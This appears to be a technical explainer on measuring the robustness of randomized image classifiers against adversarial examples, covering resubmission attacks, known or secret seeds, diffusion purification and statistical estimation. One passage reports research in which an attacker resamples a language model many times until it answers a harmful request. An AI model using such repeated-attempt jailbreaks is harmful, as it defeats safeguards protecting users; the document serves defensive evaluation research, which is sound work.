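An operator who wants the vote score has to run K predictions per answer, but the waiting time grows less than K-fold when the copies run in parallel. Kassis and colleagues measured 5.29 seconds to purify one copy of a CIFAR-10 photograph on an A100 graphics processor, 6.54 seconds for ten copies and 26.53 seconds for 128. Larger ImageNet pictures took about 7 seconds for one copy and 25 for eight. Kassis and colleagues recommend ten copies for ordinary CIFAR-10 use and 64 to 128 where security matters more than delay.

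Smoothing takes much less computation per draw because it only adds noise and runs the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to classify an ImageNet photograph from 100 noisy copies, but 110 seconds to certify a photograph.

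## Failure on any of several attempts

Some attackers need only one wrong label. Wang and colleagues give the example of an impostor trying to log in through face recognition. If the system rejects the impostor's altered photograph, the impostor can present it again, and a system that draws new random numbers each time may accept it on a later attempt.

With independent draws, the probability that the classifier labels an attacked image correctly k times in a row is p multiplied by itself k times. The k-attempt accuracy is the mean of this probability over the S test images:

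k-attempt accuracy = (1/S) Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub><sup>k</sup>,

where p<sub>j</sub> is the per-image accuracy on attacked image j. Setting k = 1 gives expected accuracy. Wang and colleagues write the same quantity for one image as (1 − p)<sup>M</sup>, because their p is the attacker's chance of success and their M is the number of submissions.

The alteration that minimizes p also minimizes p<sup>k</sup>, so an evaluator can use the same attacked images for every k. An attacker who already knows the best alteration gains nothing by using different ones across the k attempts, because the probability that the classifier is right every time is then a product of k values of p, each at least as large as the minimum.

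If w is the mean number of attempts until the first wrong label, then w = 1 + pw, because the attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability p the label is correct and the attacker has to start again. This gives w = 1/(1 − p), which is 10 attempts for p = 0.9, 2.5 for p = 0.6 and about 1.1 for p = 0.1. A few long waits pull these averages up. With p = 0.9, the attacker will more likely than not succeed by the seventh attempt.

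For the five attacked images, ten attempts give (1 + 0.349 + 0.006 + 0.006 + 0.000)/5 = 27.2%. Most of the fall from 64% happens early:

| Attempts k | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-attempt accuracy | 64.0% | 50.8% | 34.9% | 27.2% | 22.4% | 20.1% |

The deterministic classifier that is right on three of the five images stays at 60%, so it scores higher than the random one from the second attempt on. Wang and colleagues mention laboratories whose face recognition allows up to five attempts. The k = 5 column would be the relevant one for them.

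### Why expected accuracy is not enough

Of the two classifiers with an expected accuracy of 60%, the one whose answers never vary still scores 60% after ten attempts, while the one with p = 0.6 on every image scores 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%.

No classifier with the same expected accuracy can fall outside this range. The upper limit holds because p<sup>k</sup> is never more than p. The lower limit is an instance of Jensen's inequality:

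mean of p<sup>k</sup> ≥ (mean of p)<sup>k</sup>.

For k = 2, the difference between the two sides is the variance of p, which cannot be negative. For larger k, the inequality holds because the curve p<sup>k</sup> bends upwards, so spreading the values of p around their mean raises the average of p<sup>k</sup>. The two sides are equal if every image has the same p. For the five images, the limits are 1.2% and 64%, which are too far apart to narrow the answer much.

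Real classifiers can be far from the lower limit. Wang and colleagues found that, on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, DiffPure gave the right label 91.0% of the time on average, and gave it on all ten purifications for 76.6% of the images. If every image had the same p, only about 39% would have passed all ten, so the errors must have been concentrated on a minority of the photographs.

The spread of p also determines how fast the score falls as k grows. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analyse the same formula for language models. A model gets k attempts at a mathematics problem, or an attacker gets k attempts at making a model answer a harmful request, and one success is enough. For each item, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k, but the average of this chance over all items can shrink much more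 slowly, in proportion to k<sup>−b</sup> for some constant b. They prove that this happens if the density of the single-attempt success probability s is proportional to s<sup>b−1</sup> near zero, so that enough items are very hard but not impossible.

For an attacked image, s is 1 − p. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the k-attempt accuracy is exactly 1/(k + 1), or 9.1% after ten attempts and 1.0% after a hundred. A classifier with p = 0.5 on every image has the same expected accuracy, but its k-attempt accuracy falls to 0.1% after ten attempts. An evaluator therefore can't extend a ten-attempt score to 1,000 attempts by assuming that each attempt breaks the same fraction of the surviving images. Schaeffer and colleagues also show that the decline is not always slow. For one language model in their data, Llama 3 8B, attacks worked on every prompt within the sampling budget,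 and the share of surviving prompts fell faster than any power of k.

### When the number of attempts is very large

As k grows, p<sup>k</sup> approaches zero for every image with p below 1, so the score approaches the share of images with p exactly 1. An image with p = 0.999 survives ten attempts 99% of the time, 1,000 attempts 37% of the time, and 10,000 attempts less than 0.01% of the time.

In a small randomized ensemble, p can be exactly 1, because every member may be right. With Gaussian noise, p is almost never exactly 1, because the noise always has a tiny chance of being strong enough to turn the picture into something else. The limit is then close to 0% for good and bad classifiers alike, so the score means little unless k is reported with it. Some papers call a test with ten draws "worst-case robustness", which obscures the score's dependence on k.

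*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), whose classifier may reject an input instead of labelling it, notes that even an image that nobody has attacked will probably be rejected at least once if someone submits it often enough. Running a series of attacks on one image can therefore lower the measured accuracy by chance alone. To prevent this, the paper uses a fixed set of noise vectors for each attack.

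Wang and colleagues' algorithm has the same problem. It evaluates the image after every attack step and returns the lowest result. Choosing the lowest of many noisy results favours unlucky draws, even if, as they argue, using new draws for each evaluation leaks no information. As with single-draw evaluation, the ten draws that count towards the score have to be made after the attack has finished.

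### The Nag Factor

Lucas and colleagues defined a separate threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants and can do, for resubmission. They call it the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. The attacker repeatedly submits the same input unchanged, aiming to get at least one wrong label. The attacker doesn't optimise the input, so needs to see only the label. This threat model suits settings where a query requires few resources and carries little risk, and one success is very valuable.

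They illustrated it with randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10. They made 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran the base classifier on every copy, shuffled the resulting labels and split them into groups of n. The most frequent label in each group served as one prediction, so n = 100 gave 1,000 predictions per image. They calculated the accuracy after N attempts as the mean of p<sup>N</sup> over the images, where p is the share of correct predictions on an image. For comparison, a deterministic version used the same noise for every prediction, so its accuracy didn't change with N. The random version was less robust at every n they tried, including the n = 100 that Cohen and colleagues had used.

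Lucas and colleagues call the result robust accuracy, but they describe no attack in this experiment and used gradient attacks only in a separate comparison, so the test images were apparently unaltered. The experiment shows that a persistent user can get a wrong label for an ordinary photograph, but it does not measure how much resubmission adds to an attack. Resubmission could add more to an attack than it does on unaltered images, because if an attack lowers p from 1 to 0.6, each further attempt raises the chance of at least one error. It could also add less, because if an attack lowers p to 0, the first attempt already produces an error.

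The experiment also leaves out part of the published defence. Lucas and colleagues always take the most frequent label, whereas the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains if the vote is close. If an image has two possible labels and each noisy copy is classified correctly with probability p = 0.6, a vote over 100 copies, with ties broken at random, is wrong about 2.2% of the time. Ten votes are then all correct with probability 80%. With abstention at α = 0.001, the procedure returns the wrong label less than once in a million tries and usually abstains.

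Whether resubmission works on this image therefore depends on how the operator treats abstentions. If they go to a human reviewer who decides correctly, the attacker gains almost nothing. If each one counts as a failure, the classifier almost always fails at least once in ten attempts. For images in general, the guarantee is that the chance of returning a label that differs from the ideal vote is at most α per attempt, or 1 − (1 − α)<sup>N</sup> over N attempts. With α = 0.001, this limit is 1% for ten attempts but 63% for 1,000.

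### Is the deterministic version always safer?

Lucas and colleagues conclude that a random classifier is always more vulnerable than a deterministic one to a repetitive attacker. Their argument compares the random classifier with a copy of itself that uses one fixed draw d for every prediction. Let q, which is either 0 or 1, be the copy's accuracy on a given image. They claim that p<sup>N</sup> ≤ q always holds.

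This is false for some images. If the fixed draw gives the wrong label, q is 0, while p<sup>N</sup> is positive unless p is 0. For an image with p = 0.9, one fixed draw in ten is wrong. When the draw is wrong, the copy fails on every attempt, whereas the random classifier is right on all ten of ten attempts 35% of the time.

The claim does hold on average over the choice of d. The average of q is p, and p<sup>N</sup> is never more than p. With at least two attempts, p<sup>N</sup> is less than p for every p between 0 and 1. So when we also average over the images, the k-attempt accuracy of the random classifier can't exceed the average accuracy of its fixed copies on the same attacked images.

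A version of the claim also holds for individual images. If the random classifier's first draw is d, any image that survives all N draws has survived d, so the copy also classifies it correctly.

An operator who fixes the draw could still be unlucky. On a large test set, the luck mostly evens out if a draw that is bad for one image is no worse than usual for the others, but in a randomized ensemble the same draw may be bad for many images. Suppose one member is right on every attacked image and the classifier uses it 80% of the time, while the other member is wrong on every image. The random classifier scores 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 10.7%, after ten attempts. An operator who draws one member with the same probabilities and keeps it has an 80% chance of scoring 100% and a 20% chance of scoring 0%. The average is 80%, but one operator in five would do worse than with the random version.

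This assumes that both classifiers are given the same attacked image. Fixing the draw also carries a risk, because an attacker who learns d can choose another alteration to defeat it.

### Resubmitting to a system that votes

If a system answers by a vote over K draws, each resubmission gives the attacker a new vote. An image on which the vote is right with probability v<sub>K</sub>(p) survives k votes with probability v<sub>K</sub>(p)<sup>k</sup>. For the five attacked images, again treating all errors on an image as the same wrong label, the scores are:

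| Draws per vote | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 27.2% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 67.3% | 39.2% | 20.0% |
| 11 | 70.1% | 42.3% | 34.9% |
| 101 | 79.2% | 72.4% | 40.0% |

Voting over five draws raises the ten-attempt score from 27.2% to 39.2%. Nearly all of the gain comes from the image with p = 0.9, which now survives ten attempts 92% of the time instead of 35%. The two images with p = 0.6 each still survive only 2% of the time. Even with 101 draws per vote, 1,000 attempts almost certainly break both of them.

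On images where p is above one half, voting increases the average number of attempts an attacker needs to get a wrong answer. For p = 0.6, the average is 2.5 attempts without a vote and about 48 with 101 draws per vote. Wang and colleagues likewise describe voting as a defence against occasional resubmissions, but warn about its computing time and note that it makes a random defence behave more like a deterministic one.

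Voting can greatly reduce expected accuracy, but it can barely worsen the ten-attempt score. With an odd number of draws per vote, it harms only images with p below one half. Without voting, these images would be classified correctly on all ten single draws less than 0.1% of the time.

### Attackers who can try other pictures

So far the attacker has had to use one particular picture, as an impostor must use their own face. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) considers attackers who try different inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Its example is a detector of fake images. Someone who wants to damage a politician can upload many candidate fakes from anonymous accounts, and it matters little which one gets past the detector.

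A deterministic classifier offers no special protection against this attacker. If it misclassifies a fraction r of inputs, the attacker needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake, or 50 tries when r = 0.02. The attacker can then resubmit that input indefinitely and get the same wrong label each time. Out of 10,000 submissions, more than 99% would get a wrong label.

The lower limit from Jensen's inequality is also the probability that every attempt fails when the attacker picks one of the five attacked images at random each time. Each attempt fails with probability 0.64, the expected accuracy, so ten attempts all fail with probability 0.64<sup>10</sup>, or 1.2%. The same attacker fails ten times with probability 0.6% against the deterministic classifier that is right on three of the five images. The random classifier is slightly safer here, although it scored 27% and the deterministic one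 60% when the attacker had to keep using one image. The claim that randomness always helps persistent attackers therefore holds only for those who must keep using the same input.

Randomness also makes it harder to exploit a mistake repeatedly. Goodfellow explains that an input misclassified once may be classified correctly the next time, so an attacker who wants many wrong labels has to estimate each input's error rate and decide when to stop searching for a better input. An image with p = 0.6 gets a wrong label on only 40% of submissions, but the attacker may find an image like the last of the five, which gets one 90% of the time. Any input whose true label is not the most likely answer has an error rate above 50%, and Goodfellow concludes that if such an input exists, randomness alone cannot push the long-run error rate below 50%.

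### What the formula assumes

The formula p<sup>k</sup> requires a fresh, independent draw for every attempt. Some systems deliberately give the same answer whenever an input is repeated, so a second attempt with that input adds nothing. *ADS-C* (2026) describes a defence against copying a model through its answers, in which the changes made to an answer depend only on the input. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which protects against attackers who search by querying a model's scores, rejects a version that is random at each query because an attacker could resubmit an input until two different outputs appeared.

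Attempts may also share part of their randomness. For example, a system might pick one of two classifiers each morning and use it all day, where only one of them classifies the attacked image correctly. Over many days p is 0.5, so the formula gives the image a 0.1% chance of surviving ten attempts. If all ten attempts fall on the same day, the chance is 50%. More generally, if the draws are independent given the shared part, p<sup>k</sup> is a lower bound on the chance of survival, by Jensen's inequality.

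The formula counts every wrong label as a success for the attacker. An attacker who needs one particular wrong label has a smaller chance on each attempt. If p = 0.6 and the errors are spread evenly over eight wrong labels, each wrong label has probability 0.05. The attacker then fails to get the desired label in any of ten attempts with probability 60%, while the classifier returns the correct label all ten times with probability only 0.6%.

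K-attempt accuracy overstates the danger if the attacker has to act on the wrong label but cannot see it. This does not apply to an impostor at a login screen, who knows at once when an attempt has worked, or to a spammer, who may never learn which copies of a message got past the filter but profits from them anyway.

The formula assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. Chen, Carlini and Wagner argue in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that a defence on a remote server can take earlier queries into account. Goodfellow describes a simple classifier that remembers every input and abstains when one is repeated. This stops exact resubmission, but an attacker could add a little noise to each copy, and the classifier would also abstain when two users check the same legitimate email. Other systems block a user after a set number of failures. Kassis and colleagues attribute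 the usual choice of ten draws to an assumed limit like this, and object that attackers can retry as often as they like against stateless systems such as spam and phishing filters.

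## When the attacker knows the draw

So far the attacker has had to choose an alteration without knowing which random numbers the classifier will draw. An attacker who can predict the draw has an easier task. Computers usually calculate their "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed and the program can work out the draw in advance and look for an alteration that makes the classifier wrong on that draw. Fixed-draw accuracy is robust accuracy against this attacker.

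Suppose a classifier has two equally likely draws, A and B. One permitted alteration fools it on draw A only, another fools it on draw B only, and none fools it on both. An attacker who has to choose an alteration before the draw succeeds half the time with either one, so expected accuracy is 50%. An attacker who knows the draw can always pick the one that works, so fixed-draw accuracy is 0%.

For S test images,

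fixed-draw accuracy = (1/S) Σ<sub>j</sub> Pr<sub>r</sub>[f(x<sub>j</sub> + δ; r) = y<sub>j</sub> for every permitted δ].

The formula for fixed-draw accuracy puts the attacker's choice of δ inside the probability over r, not before it as in expected accuracy, so the attacker can pick a different δ for each r. For one image, fixed-draw accuracy is the probability of drawing an r for which no permitted alteration makes the classifier wrong.

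Each draw gives a deterministic classifier with its own robust accuracy, and fixed-draw accuracy is the average of these accuracies. It therefore can't exceed the robust accuracy of the best draw, and always using that draw would score at least as well. Pinot and colleagues' theorem that some mixture beats any given deterministic classifier assumes that the attacker chooses the attack before the classifier is drawn. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) adds that, with no attacker, choosing a classifier at random cannot lower the error below what single classifiers can reach. A random choice of classifier therefore improves the average score only against an attacker who doesn't know the draw.

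### The order of the scores

If the number of possible draws is finite, three of the scores always come in the same order, provided that the attacker uses the best attack for each:

k-attempt accuracy for unlimited k ≤ fixed-draw accuracy ≤ expected accuracy.

To prove this for one image, we consider only draws with nonzero probability, and we call a draw beatable if some permitted alteration of the image fools the classifier under that draw.

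1. An attacker who knows the draw succeeds whenever it is beatable. Fixed-draw accuracy is therefore 1 minus the total probability of the beatable draws.
2. An alteration chosen in advance can succeed only on beatable draws, and perhaps not on all of them. Its chance of success is at most their total probability, so expected accuracy is at least as high as fixed-draw accuracy.
3. If any draw is beatable, an attacker can keep resubmitting the alteration that defeats it until that draw comes up. The k-attempt accuracy then tends to 0, which is no higher than fixed-draw accuracy. If no draw is beatable, all three scores are 1.

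Averaging over the test images preserves the order.

The three scores can all differ on the same image. Suppose that besides draws A and B, the classifier has a third draw that no alteration defeats, and that all three are equally likely. Expected accuracy is then 67%, fixed-draw accuracy is 33%, and k-attempt accuracy for unlimited k is 0%.

For a limited number of attempts, k-attempt accuracy can be above or below fixed-draw accuracy. In the three-draw example, fixed-draw accuracy is 33%, while k-attempt accuracy is 44% after two attempts and 30% after three. The ideal vote's accuracy can also be above or below fixed-draw accuracy. With two labels, the vote is always right in this example, because each alteration fools only one draw in three. If a single alteration fooled both beatable draws, the vote would always be wrong, but fixed-draw accuracy would still be 33%.

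The proof fails when there are infinitely many possible draws. Suppose the draw can be any number between 0 and 1, and each alteration defeats only one number. An attacker who knows the draw always wins, but one who chooses an alteration in advance has no chance of success, however often they resubmit. A computer has finitely many seeds, so the order holds in principle. But if there are 4.3 billion equally likely seeds (the number that 32 bits allow) and each alteration defeats one of them, resubmission takes 4.3 billion attempts on average, so knowing the draw can help far more than any realistic number of retries.

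### Measurements with the noise fixed

Liu Yuezhang and Xue-Xin Wei measured the effect on diffusion purification in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. They used the same seeds for the attack and the test, which fixed both the noise the purifier adds at the start and the noise it adds while cleaning the picture.

| Test | No attack | Standard attack | Attack with gradient averaging | Same draw in attack and test |
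|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | 86.0% | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, limit 4/255 | 67.2% | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Fixing the noise did not reduce the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, where it scored 85.8% and 68.5%. The large drops in accuracy under attack therefore come from the attacker knowing the noise.

On ImageNet, they approximated the gradient instead of computing it through every purification step. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) warns that without exact gradients, measured robustness may reflect the limits of the test. An attack with more exact gradients might therefore lower the 29.5% further.

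Yuezhang and Wei also prepared alterations for one fixed draw and tested them on another. Accuracy was 77.4% on CIFAR-10 and 66.3% on ImageNet, so alterations made for the wrong draw reduced accuracy only slightly. Alterations for different draws pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average correlation of 0.08, where 1 means the same direction. Gradient averaging raised the correlation with the fixed-draw attack only to 0.17.

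The noise affects the purified picture much more than the attacker's changes do. When Yuezhang and Wei varied the noise, the purified versions of a picture spread over a radius of about 3.3. With the noise fixed, altered versions that started within a radius of about 1.0 ended up within 0.24. The purifier therefore shrinks the attacker's changes, which explains why some accuracy remains even when the attacker knows the draw. How much remains depends on the purifier's settings. With the noise fixed, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.1% with 10 noise steps, 23.7% with 100 and 35.3% with 150.

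*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar measurement and also tests attackers who know only part of the draw. The tests used the first 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The same classifier without purification scored 0%.

| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
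| Noise added at the start | 45.4% |
| Noise added during cleaning | 35.3% |
| All of it | 16.8% |

Knowing only the starting noise lowers accuracy by 2 points and knowing only the cleaning noise lowers it by 12, but knowing both lowers it by 30. When the attacker knows only one, the other apparently changes the purified picture enough to make most attacks fail. Liu and colleagues also tested a purifier that adds noise only at the start, and it lost nearly all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise. Measuring fixed-draw accuracy therefore requires fixing all the random numbers.

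### Masked gradients or real protection?

Yuezhang and Wei call the part of measured robustness that remains when the draw is fixed "bona fide" and the rest the "randomness residual". On CIFAR-10 the residual is 48 points under the standard attack and 36 points with gradient averaging. They attribute the residual to gradient masking, meaning that the randomness hides the direction in which an attack would work. They consider even gradient averaging a transfer attack, meaning an attack prepared on one classifier and used on another, because the attacker targets the average over all draws but has to fool a single draw.

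In the two-draw example, the residual is 50 points even though the attacker knows both alterations and when each works. The attacker lacks only the draw, and can't do better than 50% when choosing before it. "Masking" is therefore too strong a word for the whole residual, which combines two gaps. A better attack would close the gap between the evaluator's attack and the best alteration anyone could choose before the draw. No attack chosen before the draw can close the remaining gap, between that best alteration and the fixed-draw attack. Subtracting 23.7 from 59.3 gives only the sum of the two gaps.

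Liu and colleagues also find that the purifier is weak at removing attacks once its noise is known, but they conclude that randomness still gives real protection, even if the attacker knows every possible draw. They gave the attacker a list of 128 noise settings and averaged the gradient over all of them. One small step in that direction raised the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, much less than a step aimed at one known setting.

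Their evidence supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because they took one step along an average gradient. Dbouk and Shanbhag had shown that, for randomized ensembles, following an average gradient need not lead to the best alteration.

Another of their experiments shows that part of the gap comes from weak attacks. On the same purifier, accuracy was 60.3% when the attacker used one draw per gradient, 47.3% with ten draws and 20 attack steps, and 41.0% with twenty draws and 200 steps. At least 6 of the 30 points between 47.3% and 16.8% were therefore due to the weaker attack. The other 24 could be real protection, a weakness no one has yet learned to exploit, or both.

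The two sides also make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Those who treat only fixed-draw accuracy as genuine assume the attacker has the draw before choosing the alteration. Liu and colleagues consider this realistic if the attacker knows the seed or the initial state of the random number generator. They add that the usual white-box attacker, who knows the weights but not the noise, does not have "a complete white box", because the noise is one of the classifier's inputs. This description is fair, but it doesn't settle which attacker to defend against. Cryptographers, for comparison, assume the attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key.

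Counting unpredictability as protection, as Pinot and colleagues do, assumes that the attacker can't learn the draw and has few attempts. An expected accuracy of 59.3% is compatible with any ten-attempt score from 0.5% to 59.3%. The purifier could therefore do better or much worse than 23.7% against an attacker who retries without knowing the noise, and fixed-draw accuracy can't substitute for measuring its accuracy against that attacker.

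Recent evaluations still have the attacker choose an input before the scoring noise is drawn. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages, averages gradients over two noise draws at each attack step and then scores the finished page on fresh draws. This is a reasonable test of a system with unpredictable noise, but it would overstate the robustness of one that restarts its random number generator from the same published seed before each answer.

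### A fixed seed for every prediction

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness wherever possible. They propose resetting the seed before each prediction, so that the classifier always uses the same noise. This removes the Nag Factor, because resubmitting an image always gives the same answer. The drawback is that the attacker may learn the noise.

Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure with fixed seeds on CIFAR-10 photographs. One version used the same seed for every prediction, and others cycled through a short list. Robust accuracy was 67% with one seed, 83% with two and 88% with three, which matched the original random defence. They infer that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning process, since the version with one seed has 76% of the original robust accuracy. But their general claim that a deterministic version is no less robust does not fit the 21-point drop with one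 seed.

The 67% also looks hard to reconcile with the 23.7% that Yuezhang and Wei report, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Lucas and colleagues | Yuezhang and Wei |
|---|---|---|
| Noise they set out to fix | Added at the start | Added at the start and during cleaning |
| Purifier | DiffPure's published code | A diffusion model that cleans in separate steps (DDPM) |
| Attack | A-PGD, from the standard test suite AutoAttack | PGD, the usual repeated gradient step |
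| Random version | 88% | 71.9%, or 59.3% with gradient averaging |
| Fixed version | 67% | 23.7% |

The fixed noise may matter most. Kassis and colleagues hold that the cleaning adds noise too. If they are right, and resetting the seed did not also fix that noise, the "one-seed" version was still partly random. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this would make a large difference, since knowing only the starting noise barely helped their attacker.

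The attack was probably weaker too, since it left even the random version with 88% accuracy. Liu and colleagues question whether AutoAttack is reliable for diffusion purification. So the 67% is best read as an upper limit on fixed-draw accuracy, and the true value could be far lower.

The rapid rise to 88% is weak evidence of how many seeds a safe system needs. Lucas and colleagues do not describe adapting the attack to the cycle, so successive gradients may have come from different noise patterns and pulled the attack in different directions. An attacker who knew the three seeds could average over those three patterns, or time each submission so that the right pattern came up.

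Fixing the noise also creates a problem for randomized smoothing. The certificate of Cohen and colleagues still holds for the ideal vote, but a sample estimates that vote reliably only if the noise is independent of the image. An attacker who knows the noise can choose an image on which that sample gives the wrong answer while the ideal vote is still right. With a single noisy copy, the system is just the base classifier applied to the image plus a known pattern, so the attacker can attack it like any other undefended classifier. Lucas and colleagues accept that the certificate no longer applies once the noise is fixed and known.

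In their gradient attacks, however, smoothing with fixed noise was about as robust as smoothing with random noise once the vote used five or more copies. This shows only that their attack did not benefit from the fixed noise, whereas a certificate would rule out every attack within its radius. They suggest studying directly how much an attacker gains from knowing the seed.

A deterministic version makes masked gradients easier to detect. Lucas and colleagues tested points on a regular grid in low-dimensional slices of the space around each image, without using gradients. They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that earlier work had broken. The grid search found mistakes on 95% of the images where any of their methods found one, while a single run of a gradient attack found mistakes on 63%. On an undefended classifier, the figures were 98% and 92%. The larger gap is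 a sign that the defence hides mistakes from gradient attacks without removing them. If the noise were redrawn at each grid point, the evaluator would have to test every point many times to get the same information.

### Secret seeds and seeds computed from the image

An operator could try to keep both benefits by fixing the seed and keeping it secret, or by computing a separate seed from each image. For the two-draw example, the table gives the probability that the classifier is right on every attempt under each choice. In the last column, the attacker may switch between the two alterations and make tiny further changes that don't affect whether the alterations work.

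| Source of the draw | One attempt | Ten copies of one altered image | Ten different altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh and unpredictable | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One fixed seed, public | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One fixed seed, secret | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Computed from the image by a secret rule | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Computed from the image by a public rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A secret fixed seed stops an attacker from succeeding by resubmitting the same image, but the attacker can still try an alteration that works against draw A and then one that works against draw B. This takes longer when there are many possible draws, but the attacker learns something about the seed from every answer. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can run each candidate seed on a test image and discard those that disagree with the real system. If each image rules out half the candidates, twenty images reduce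 a million seeds to about one. A long seed prevents this by making the list of candidates too long to search.

The attacker can also leave the seed alone and search for an alteration using only the system's answers. Fixing the seed makes this easier because it removes the random variation that hampered HopSkipJump. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that randomness hinders such attacks.

Secrecy also depends on the software that produces the random numbers. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes an attack on image generators in which the attacker replaces this software with a version whose seed they have chosen. Changing a secret seed every day limits the damage from a leak but gives a patient attacker one new draw per day.

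If the seed is computed from the image, different images get different draws, but an exact copy always gets the same one. *ADS-C* notes that its own defence therefore has the drawback that it always misclassifies the same inputs. This helps an attacker who wants to reuse a successful image.

If the rule gives unrelated seeds to different images, the attacker can also get a new draw by changing one of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by a single step. Such a change would usually leave p, the per-image accuracy over draws, almost the same. On average, the attacker would then need to try about as many slightly different copies as they would need attempts against fresh noise.

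If the rule is public, the attacker can run this search on their own copy of the classifier. They make small changes to the image, compute the draw for each version, and submit only a version that they know the classifier will get wrong. A limit on login attempts or a fee per query would therefore not slow them down. The operator could keep the rule secret, or compute the seed from a coarse version of the image so that most tiny changes leave the draw unchanged. But some changes will still alter the coarse version, and an attacker who may shift every colour value by up to 8 steps can easily make one.

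## Estimating the scores from a limited number of draws

The examples so far have treated each image's accuracy p as known. In practice, evaluators estimate it from a few draws on a few hundred images, which introduces two sources of error. Other images might have been easier or harder to attack, and other draws would have given some of the same images different labels.

### The precision of a score from 256 images

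If an evaluator classifies each of S attacked images once and a share A of the labels is correct, the standard error of the score, its typical distance from the true value, is about

√(A(1 − A)/S).

For 256 images and a score of 50%, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so the true expected accuracy could plausibly be between 44% and 56%. The interval narrows to ±3 points with 1,000 images and ±1 point with 10,000.

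With n draws per image, the squared standard error is

[variance of p + (mean of p(1 − p))/n] / S.

Extra draws reduce only the term that comes from the classifier's randomness, not the variance of p, which measures how much the images differ from one another. The table gives the standard error for 256 images with a mean p of 50%.

| How p varies between images | 1 draw | 10 draws | Unlimited draws |
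|---|---|---|---|
| Half have p = 0, half have p = 1 | 3.1 points | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| All have p = 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Extra draws therefore make the estimate of expected accuracy more precise only if many images have a p far from both 0 and 1. Classifying 2,560 images once each would give a standard error of 1.0 in every row, but the evaluator would have to attack ten times as many images. An attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step already runs the classifier 1,000 times per image, so ten more draws for scoring add only 1% to the number of runs.

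An evaluator can estimate the standard error without knowing how p varies. They calculate a score for each image, such as its share of correct draws, and divide the standard deviation of these scores by √S. The result includes both errors if every image gets its own independent draws. If the program resets its seed before each image, all images share the same noise, and adding images may no longer average out an unlucky draw.

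Repeating a test on the same images measures only the error from the draws. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports the standard deviation over five runs for each random classifier. One defence, tested on 1,000 images, had a mean accuracy of 26.3% and a standard deviation of 0.85 points. The formula for a single draw gives a total standard error of 1.4 points, so the choice of images probably contributed more error than the draws.

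When two attacks are tested on the same images, a hard set of images affects both, so the evaluator should instead count the images on which their results differ. Kassis and colleagues dismiss a gap of three images out of 256 as insignificant. If the attacks differed on only those three, equally good attacks would produce a result this one-sided 25% of the time. A gap of six images would be stronger evidence if one attack won on all six images where they differed (3%) than if it won on nine and lost on three (15%). The two overall percentages aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

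### Estimating k-attempt accuracy

The obvious way to estimate p<sup>k</sup> is to take the observed share of correct draws, c/n, and raise it to the power k. This "plug-in" estimate is too high on average. With a single draw it is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong, whatever the value of k, so its average is simply p. For an image with p = 0.9, one draw suggests a ten-attempt accuracy of 0.90 on average, but the true value is 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.349. More draws reduce the error slowly:

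| Draws n | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average plug-in estimate of 0.349 | 0.900 | 0.626 | 0.506 | 0.432 | 0.366 |

Testing more images does not help, because the estimate is never too low on average for any image.

An unbiased estimate is

C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k draws in which every label is correct. Any one group is entirely correct with probability p<sup>k</sup>, so the share averages p<sup>k</sup> as well.

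For 18 correct labels in 20 draws and k = 10, the estimate is 0.237, which is lower than 0.9<sup>10</sup> (about 0.349). If p is 0.9, the average estimate over all possible results is exactly 0.9<sup>10</sup>, because runs with 19 or 20 correct labels give estimates of 0.5 and 1, which offset the lower ones.

If n equals k, the estimate is 1 when every draw is correct and 0 otherwise. Counting an image as broken if any of ten fresh draws fails therefore gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the ten-attempt score. For an image with p = 0.9, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.48 with ten draws, 0.29 with 20 and 0.12 with 100.

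Researchers who test programs written by language models use the same formula with success and failure exchanged. They estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes its tests, as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where c of n programs passed. If c is instead the number of wrong labels in n predictions on an attacked image, the formula estimates the attacker's chance of at least one success in k attempts.

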